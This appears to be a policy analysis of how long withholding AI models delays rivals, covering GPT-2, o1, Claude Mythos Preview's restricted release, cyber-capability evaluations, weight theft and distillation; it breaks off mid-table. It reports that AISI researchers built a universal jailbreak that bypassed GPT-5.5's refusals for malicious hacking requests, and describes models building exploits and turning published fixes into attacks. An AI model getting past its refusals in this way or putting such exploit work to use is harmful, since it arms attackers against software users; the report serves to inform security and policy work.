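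Cloutier and colleagues compared open models with the first closed model of each technical era, and found that catching up took half as long in each era as in the one before. Open models took about five to six months to match the first leading models built to act as agents. The researchers still preferred the closed Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, though the open Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists it as about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

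None of these figures measures how much delay secrecy causes. Even if closed developers published all their methods, open developers would still need chips, data and staff, and Chinese developers in particular are short of chips. Publishing the weights would close the gap at once, but only until the next closed model appeared.

The figures can also understate how long a company has a capability to itself, because they start from the day it releases a model. GPT-4's release came 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The figures can overstate that time when a rival catches up without publishing its weights. Between February and April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a closed model that scored between 156.1 and 156.7 on Epoch AI's index. The three companies were only weeks apart, although the public waited months for weights of that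 quality.

### The delay from each model

Anyone with suitable computers can use published weights immediately. Cottier estimated that running BLOOM for a day cost about $240 and could generate 150 million words. Withholding the weights of GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore caused nearly all of the delay for outside researchers who wanted them, although they could do some work with smaller versions or paid access.

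Secrecy delayed rival laboratories much less, because they could build their own models once they knew what was possible. The best evidence that it delayed them at all is that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months.

| | GPT-2: weights of the largest version | GPT-3: a comparable model at a rival laboratory | GPT-3: comparable weights for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First holder had it | By early 2019 (OpenAI) | About October 2019 (OpenAI) | About October 2019 (OpenAI) |
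| A second party had it | By August 2019 (more than five groups) | December 2020 (DeepMind) | May 2022 (researchers approved by Meta) |
| Widely available | Between August and November 2019 | From 2021, among large companies | By July 2022, as BLOOM |
| Delay, low | 0.3 years, if capable groups had trained their own copies by about June 2019 | 0 years, if DeepMind would not have started sooner | 0 years, if paid access met every need |
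| Delay, central | 0.5 years, if the Brown students' copy was as useful as the original | 0.3 years, if DeepMind would have started four months sooner | 1.9 years, if researchers would have used weights published with the paper |
| Delay, high | 0.7 years, if users had to wait for OpenAI's own release | 1.2 years, if DeepMind could have had the weights in October 2019 | 2.6 years, if OpenAI could have published the weights in October 2019 |

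The estimate for o1 covers the time until an open-weight model matched it. The one for AlphaFold 3 covers academic use only.

| | o1: a comparable open-weight model | AlphaFold 3: code and weights for academics |
|---|---|---|
| First holder had it | By September 2024 (OpenAI) | By May 2024 (Google DeepMind) |
| A second party had it | January 2025 (DeepSeek), or May 2025 on a stricter comparison | By November 2024 (academics) |
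| Widely available | From January 2025, as R1 | From November 2024, for non-commercial use |
| Delay, low | 0 years, if DeepSeek needed the whole time for its own training and testing | 0 years, if the website met most needs |
| Delay, central | 0.2 years, if a published method would have saved about two months | 0.3 years, if about half of the work had to wait for the code |
| Delay, high | 0.7 years, if OpenAI could have published the weights in September 2024 | 0.5 years, if all of the work had to wait |

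## Claude Mythos Preview and the models that matched it, 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool, a more specific purpose than OpenAI had for delaying GPT-2.

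### Why Anthropic limited access

An attacker has to find a vulnerability (a mistake in a program's code that someone could misuse) and then develop an exploit (a working way to misuse it). AI models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Mythos Preview stood out at developing exploits. It produced 181 from a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two.

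Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that the model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In another test, the model combined several Linux flaws into an attack that took complete control of a machine. Anthropic said it would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. It planned to try these safeguards first on less capable models.

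Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access to the model to check their own code and open-source software. Eleven of them joined an initiative called Project Glasswing: Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network company Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

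Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release similar models in 6 to 18 months. But Axios also reported that OpenAI was already finishing one, which it planned to offer to a small set of companies.

Organisations outside the group had to wait. Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. The partners mostly made widely used software. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks run on specialised programs that Anthropic's engineers did not know well enough to check, and an attacker who did understand them could find such a model very useful. Schneier and Lie wanted Anthropic to share more data, including the model's false-alarm rate, and to give independent researchers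 access, but they did not call for a general release.

### The lead over GPT-5.5

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Mythos Preview on isolated exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and on simulated networks, which a model has to attack from start to finish. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. In its first report on the model, AISI also gave it a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

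On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert exercises in AISI's comparison, while Mythos Preview solved 68.6% and OpenAI's previous model 52.4%. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. On both tests, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview was small enough to be chance. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

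However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no other model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Glasswing's partners had this version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. GPT-5.5 had therefore caught up with a version that Anthropic had already improved on.

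Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also compared the two models. It used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an exploit it can build from each. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On a set of 285 break-in exercises, GPT-5.5 led 70.5% to 65.6%, so Anthropic's remaining lead was mainly in building exploits.

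That lead was gone by August, when OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on ExploitBench. The Chinese company that published this figure gave a score only about three points higher than CAISI's in the case they both tested. OpenAI therefore took little more than four months to pass the version that Glasswing's partners received, less than the shortest time Graham had forecast.

AISI thinks models gain such skills largely as a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. If so, every leading laboratory is on the way to building a model like Mythos Preview, whether or not it intends to.

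### What GPT-5.5's wider release meant

Anyone could use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT, but OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version to limit its use for hacking. It gave versions with fewer restrictions only to defenders it had vetted. AISI measured what the model could do, which was more than OpenAI intended to let the public do with it.

GPT-5.5's safeguards were not reliable. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypassed its refusals for every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. A determined attacker may therefore have been able to use much of the model's ability within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI could still monitor and ban accounts, which a developer cannot do once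 people have downloaded a model's weights.

The Decoder wrote that the results suggested either that Anthropic's extra caution was unnecessary or that it had limited the release because it was short of computing power. The case against the caution is weaker now that the partners' version has proved well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits. The computing shortage is harder to rule out, because it would have led to the same decision as a safety concern.

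Anthropic widened access in stages. In June it gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. By October it had merged Glasswing with another programme into a system with three levels of access, as Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

### How close open-weight models came

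Safeguards on open-weight models offer little protection because users can remove them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In July, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The July figure came mainly from GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On isolated exercises it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated networks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it similar to a closed model from February. A few months make a large difference in this field. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete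 was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about 40% as long.

These comparisons were all with models older than Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that they did not show how soon an open model would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability. GLM-5.2 scored just 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation.

Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and let selected security firms try it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai then released the weights. The company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them afterwards.

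Z.ai wrote on its page for GLM-5.3 that the model's hacking skill had "developed faster than we expected". The company had continued training the model behind GLM-5.2 rather than training a new one from scratch, and in two months the scores for building exploits had more than doubled.

| Z.ai's published results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
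| ExploitBench (building exploits in a browser engine) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built within six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 beat the American models only on CyberGym, and the Anthropic model in that comparison was Claude Fable 5, not Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 solved about ten more of the 1,507 tasks than Fable 5 did. Epoch AI had already described CyberGym as essentially saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. GLM-5.3 was far behind on the two tests of building exploits.

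GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview can only be compared using results from different testers. On ExploitBench, Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% and CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2%. Z.ai had also scored GLM-5.2 three points higher than CAISI did, so the real gap was probably closer to six points than three. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking and matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. That means January or February, before Mythos Preview came out, if counted from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, or March or April if counted from October.

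By December 2026, no open-weight model had clearly reached Mythos Preview's level, but GLM-5.3 had come close in the skill that had worried Anthropic most. These measurements end in October, so a later open-weight model may have matched Mythos Preview.

### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Outsiders can't count how many they fixed, because companies often repair their own software without saying who or what found the problem. However, Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

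The work on open-source software is easier to follow, because Anthropic keeps a public record of it. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for all its models as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

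*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a much lower count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Both counts rely on Anthropic's data. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Garrity counted only the entries that Anthropic's detailed list marks as fixed. Even by the higher count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known fix.

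*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May, or 6%. By November the share had risen to 12%, and many of the later reports were recent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the public list grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between early September and early November. Over the same period, only 15 more entries were marked as fixed, and duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had warned that if flaws sat unreported, other people would find them first.

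There were too few people to check the results. Anthropic said in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000. The company began offering free scans to maintainers, who would check the results themselves. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside review.

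This moved much of the work to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy figure covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, so it doesn't contradict his experience. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical severity, while maintainers put the share at 51.3%.

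Garrity doubts that the flaws were very dangerous. VulnCheck linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. That is weak evidence, because attackers would also have made little use of dangerous flaws if defenders repaired them in time. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and has an interest in the argument, though Cornelißen confirmed its individual figures.

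Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Defenders therefore need to install fixes quickly as well as write them, and Anthropic's count of 629 doesn't show how many users had installed them.

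### Whether smaller models could find the same flaws

The security company Aisle reported that small, cheap, publicly available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. If so, restricting access to Mythos Preview kept less from attackers than the announcement suggested. Attackers could compensate for a weaker model by running many copies in parallel.

However, recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Models may also raise many false alarms. Schneier and Lie pointed to research in which models that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in code that had already been corrected.

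Epoch AI largely accepted the argument that other models matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them. The surge in published vulnerabilities coincided with Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Results from curl also support this. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools, and in May Mythos Preview found one further vulnerability, which was minor, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. It considered the improvement in building exploits large and clear.

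Restricting the model therefore made more sense as a way to keep attackers from using it to build exploits than as a way to give defenders a unique tool for finding flaws. Defenders could have found many of the flaws with models already on sale if someone had paid for the search.

### The delay to rival laboratories and open weights

The estimates below cover skill at building exploits. OpenAI was already finishing a similar model when Anthropic announced its own, so limiting access probably did not slow OpenAI at all. OpenAI needed four months to surpass the partners' version, but it most likely spent that time on its own training and testing.

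Developers of open-weight models might have gained more from a general release, because they could have trained on Mythos Preview's answers. Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of training on answers from two other American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. The central estimate of about two months is a guess, in line with the estimate for o1. The high estimate assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have published the weights, giving attackers immediate access to the model without enforceable safeguards.

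| | Rival laboratories | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| First holder had it | By April 2026 (Anthropic) | By April 2026 (Anthropic) |
| A second party had it | April 2026 (OpenAI, level with an early version), or by August 2026 on a stricter comparison | Not clearly by December 2026, though GLM-5.3 came close in August |
| Widely available | Not by December 2026 without safeguards | Not clearly by December 2026 |
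| Delay, low | 0 years, if OpenAI gained nothing from seeing the model | 0 years, if open developers needed the whole time for their own work |
| Delay, central | 0 years, because OpenAI's own model was nearly ready | 0.2 years, if Anthropic's methods or the model's answers would have saved about two months |
| Delay, high | 0.4 years, if OpenAI could have matched the partners' version at once | 0.7 years by December 2026 and still growing, if Anthropic could have published the weights in April |

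## Model weights: leaks, theft and copying through outputs

A company that withholds a model still has to stop other people from copying its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and, by RAND's estimate, could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), so $1,000 would buy about 150 million words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

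Stolen model weights are more useful to a thief than most earlier secrets were, because they work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable computers. Soviet engineers who had IBM's manuals still had to make the chips, and Chinese engineers who have studied ASML's machines still cannot get good enough mirrors. Weights also help a thief who is short of chips, because the owner has already done the training. Training a model like GPT-4 would occupy thousands of Nvidia's H200 chips for months, but one or two servers with eight H200s each can hold a copy of a model with a trillion weights.

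The large size of weights does help the defender, because an engineer can memorise an architecture but not a trillion numbers. RAND also points out that most employees can do their work without reading the full weights, by sending the model questions through an interface that returns only answers.

### How limits on outgoing data help

A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. A thief could copy them in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, or in about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second.

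The extra time gives the defenders more chances to notice the theft. If they have a 20% chance of spotting it each day, the chance that a thief finishes a T-day copy undetected is 0.8^T, or about 98% for the fast connection and 8% for the slow one. If the defenders notice after one day on the slow connection, the thief has less than 9% of the weights.

A tight enough limit on outbound data can protect model weights even if nobody notices the theft. At 50 kilobytes per second, copying a terabyte takes 231 days, by which time other companies may have caught up with the model. That limit still allows about 8,000 words of text per second, which is enough for a research team.

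A popular product has to send out far more data. If a company's customers receive a trillion words a day, at about six bytes per word, about a terabyte of text leaves its data centres every four hours. The company cannot cap its total traffic below that, so it has to distinguish ordinary answers from stolen weights and guard every data centre that holds a copy. Strict limits on outgoing data therefore suit models that a company uses only in-house. They also don't prevent someone from physically stealing a disk that holds the weights.

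Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called them preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very hard to copy the weights before someone noticed. They were among more than 100 security measures, including a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights.

### Earlier leaks

The American company RSA Data Security sold a cipher called RC4 and kept its design a trade secret until someone anonymously posted the code on the internet. RC4 was one of the ciphers that American companies could export with 40-bit keys, so many products already used it. The code was short, and any competent programmer who had seen it could write a compatible version. The company could still sell its software but could not make the method secret again.

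A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a secret NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers. Criminals or spies soon built it into WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, locked people's files and demanded payment. Microsoft had already issued a fix, and although many computers did not have it, each installation made EternalBlue less useful. A company whose model weights leak has no such remedy, because it cannot alter or switch off the copies.

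RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but these included many people outside the company, any of whom could pass the weights on. A copy was circulating online by 8 March 2023. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4. Weights that a laboratory keeps on its own servers are harder to steal, so the LLaMA leak is weak evidence of how long a well-guarded model would stay secret.

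### How much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project

Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Two of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. With two sources, Soviet scientists could be more confident the design was genuine. They copied it for their first test in 1949, four years after the first American test.

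The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb within a few years without any spies. By most estimates, the spies saved it one or two years. Even with stolen documents, Soviet engineers still had to build the reactors and plants to produce plutonium. They also used an official American account of the project, published days after the bombing of Hiroshima, as a checklist of problems to solve.

The time saved may still have mattered, and espionage also weakened another American policy. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. The Soviet Union would have found it slow and expensive to separate enough bomb-grade uranium from the poorer ore left to it, but it could use that ore to make plutonium. The stolen design therefore made the shortage of good ore less of an obstacle. Stolen weights could weaken the controls on AI chips in a similar but more direct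 way, because the thief would have the finished product and not only its design.

Most of the Manhattan Project's spies acted out of political conviction, so checks for debts or greed would have missed them. The project also needed scarce talent quickly and could not be selective in hiring. AI laboratories have a similar problem because they compete for a small number of researchers from all over the world.

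### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies, and defined five levels of security for model weights. The researchers considered 38 distinct routes of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professional criminals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should hold against the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 against their top-priority operations.

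Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that security level 5 has to withstand the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They developed the draft standard through workshops with former government officials, data-centre operators and security staff from AI companies.

A laboratory that followed the draft would train and run its most important models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in "enclaves" within that network, each in a single building, where only approved software could run. Equipment at the edge of each enclave would limit how fast data could leave. The draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from secure areas and forbids anyone to enter them alone.

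These rules would make research harder. Companies increasingly spread training over several sites, but under the draft two enclaves could not have a direct network connection. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible. They also found that the AI chips on sale lacked some of the security features they wanted. The chips' makers did not claim to protect them against physical tampering, and adding such features takes years.

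### How far laboratories had got by December 2026

Security reviews put two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, at about level 3 or slightly below it. The *Financial Times* reported the findings on 4 December 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August the company had written that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through previously unknown flaws, and that no leading developer met that standard.

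*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, also puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 and lists some of their lapses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, even though Anthropic had restricted its release for safety reasons. They could use the model, which is much less serious than taking its weights.

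Anthropic aimed its 2025 measures at sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds to level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended about level 2 to level 4 depending on a model's abilities, with level 4 for models that could do AI research almost without people. These recommendations were plans for future models and did not describe the company's existing security.

Competition discourages companies from adopting stronger protections than their rivals. Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pausing if it could not implement the necessary protections in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that some protections, including one of RAND's security levels, now depend on other companies matching them. Anthropic argued that it might otherwise fall behind less careful rivals, which would also be bad for safety.

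*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each extra layer of security costs a company much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. Companies will therefore spend too little unless a government pays part of the cost or requires the work. More money would not fully solve the problem, because a private company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a state can. Thiergart and colleagues list this among the questions they could not settle.

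By late 2026, the US government had not taken responsibility for securing the AI laboratories. In November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging it to treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. Earlier that month, the government had removed model weights from its export-control list. That rule would have done little against theft anyway, because it relied on people applying for licences, which spies would not do.

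The group behind the draft standard wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Until then, it is safest to assume that a capable state could steal a leading model's weights if it made this a priority.

### Distillation

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model learns from examples that are often clearer and more consistent than text from the internet. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because the new model can also learn the steps, which is partly why OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning.

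A rival can copy a model through its answers without breaking in, because the company sells those answers. Limits on outgoing data don't help, because the answers leave the data centre as ordinary traffic. Sixteen million answers of 1,000 words each would take up about 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of our trillion-weight model.

Companies also distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about rivals who distil somebody else's model in breach of its terms of use.

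The American companies say such copying has happened on a large scale. Lawfare reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all complained of it in February 2026. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it blamed on Chinese laboratories. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might make. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries.

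### The American agencies' warning

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They considered distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

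The advisory alleges that Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. It also alleges that MiniMax copied reasoning and programming skills from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, and that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The allegation about Z.ai fits what researchers at Graphistry suspected about GLM-5.2.

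The section on DeepSeek is less convincing. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7, GPT-5, Grok 4 and several others on the list existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out in September 2025, after the period they gave. These errors make the list poor evidence of how the original R1 was built, though DeepSeek may still have distilled American models.

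The Chinese embassy had already called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Ten days after the advisory, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

The agencies advised American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they found with one another, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers. Honest customers mistaken for copiers could then get worse answers without knowing it.

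### How much distillation narrows the gap

The agencies wrote that distillation gave Chinese companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines", but did not say by how many months. The White House had been more cautious in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the copies did not reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also said the copies appeared to match those models at a fraction of the cost.

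A copier cannot start until the original model is available, and then has to collect its answers, train a new model on them and test it. If Z.ai did use GPT-5.5 for GLM-5.2, it had about two months between the two releases. Distillation alone can therefore bring a rival to within a few months of the leader but not past it.

The gap's size over time offers little evidence that distillation is closing it. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and on Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models were slightly further behind in 2026 than in the previous three years, even though the alleged distillation campaigns had grown. The gap in hacking skills did shrink over roughly the same period. Nobody knows how large either gap would have been without distillation, and the chip shortage may also have slowed Chinese developers.

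Two cases suggest that developers often don't need to copy the leading model to come close to it. DeepSeek came close to o1 without seeing its full reasoning, and Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, although Mythos Preview was never on public sale. Both developers may have learned from other American models that were on sale.

Distillation probably saves a capable Chinese developer a few months at most, and two months is a reasonable guess. It may reduce costs more than it reduces development time.

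### What a stolen model is worth

Suppose a rival would match a model in g months by its own efforts. If it steals the weights on the day the owner finishes training, it saves at most about g months. If it steals them when the model is a months old and needs s months to put them to use, it saves

g − a − s months

If g = 7 months, a thief who steals the weights after three months and needs one month to exploit them saves three months. Weights lose value quickly, and they are worth almost nothing to a thief once an open-weight model is equally good.

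A thief who keeps access to the laboratory is a much bigger problem than one who steals a single set of weights. They can copy each new model instead of training their own, and so stay nearly level with the owner for years without learning to train a leading model. Finding and removing an intruder may matter more than preventing any one theft.

The calculation changes if the model can speed up AI research. Suppose it makes its owner's research f times as fast, and a rival needs g months to build one as good. In those months, the owner does research that would otherwise have taken f × g months. With a threefold speed-up and a six-month gap, that is 18 months of ordinary research before the rival has the same tool. If the rival instead steals the weights on the first day and has as many chips as the owner, the owner can't build up that lead.

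The gap is still six months in this example, but more progress happens in each month. A shortage of chips would limit what the thief gains. A laboratory with a tenth of the owner's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies of the stolen model, and would have less computing power for experiments. The American chip controls would therefore still hold back a Chinese thief in this case, but they would do much less to stop someone who needs only a few copies, such as a criminal looking for flaws in a bank's software.

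Criminals and small states that steal a model's weights gain a head start that lasts until anyone can download an equally capable model. A few months can be long enough to do serious damage, and the owner cannot monitor how the stolen weights are used or stop the thief from removing any safeguards.

### Which weights need the costliest protection

Level 5 makes most sense for models that greatly speed up AI research. Thiergart and colleagues likewise have in mind a laboratory close to automating its research. Such a laboratory would earn more of its money from the model's discoveries and less from selling access, so it could more easily keep the model on an isolated network. Level 5 also makes sense for models with a dangerous skill that no open-weight model comes close to matching, as was the case with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

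In both groups, the need for extra security is temporary. A model that was the best in the world in January may need only ordinary commercial security by the end of the year. A laboratory would have perhaps one or two models at a time that justify the full cost, and it could move each one out of the secure buildings once others have caught up.

However, the buildings take years to plan, and the company has to decide on them before it knows what its future models can do. Even the six-month target for switching to level 5 is too slow if a model's lead also lasts six months and the laboratory begins the switch when training ends, because the lead will be over by the time the protection is ready. The laboratory needs the protection in place before training starts, because a thief can also take a partly trained model.

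Security measures cost money and can also shorten a laboratory's lead by slowing its research. If a laboratory has a 30% chance each year of losing a six-month lead to theft, its expected loss is 1.8 months a year. Measures that removed this risk but slowed research by more than 15% would reduce the lead by more than they saved. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which falls mostly on people outside the laboratory and is the main reason for governments to get involved.

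### The delay from keeping weights secret

For people who need the weights themselves, nearly the whole gap between closed and open-weight models counts as delay, as with GPT-2 and GPT-3. The estimate for LLaMA covers the short time between Meta's restricted release and the leak.

| | LLaMA: weights for the general public | Leading closed models of 2026: equally good weights for the general public |
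|---|---|---|
| First holder had it | By early 2023 (Meta) | At various dates (American companies) |
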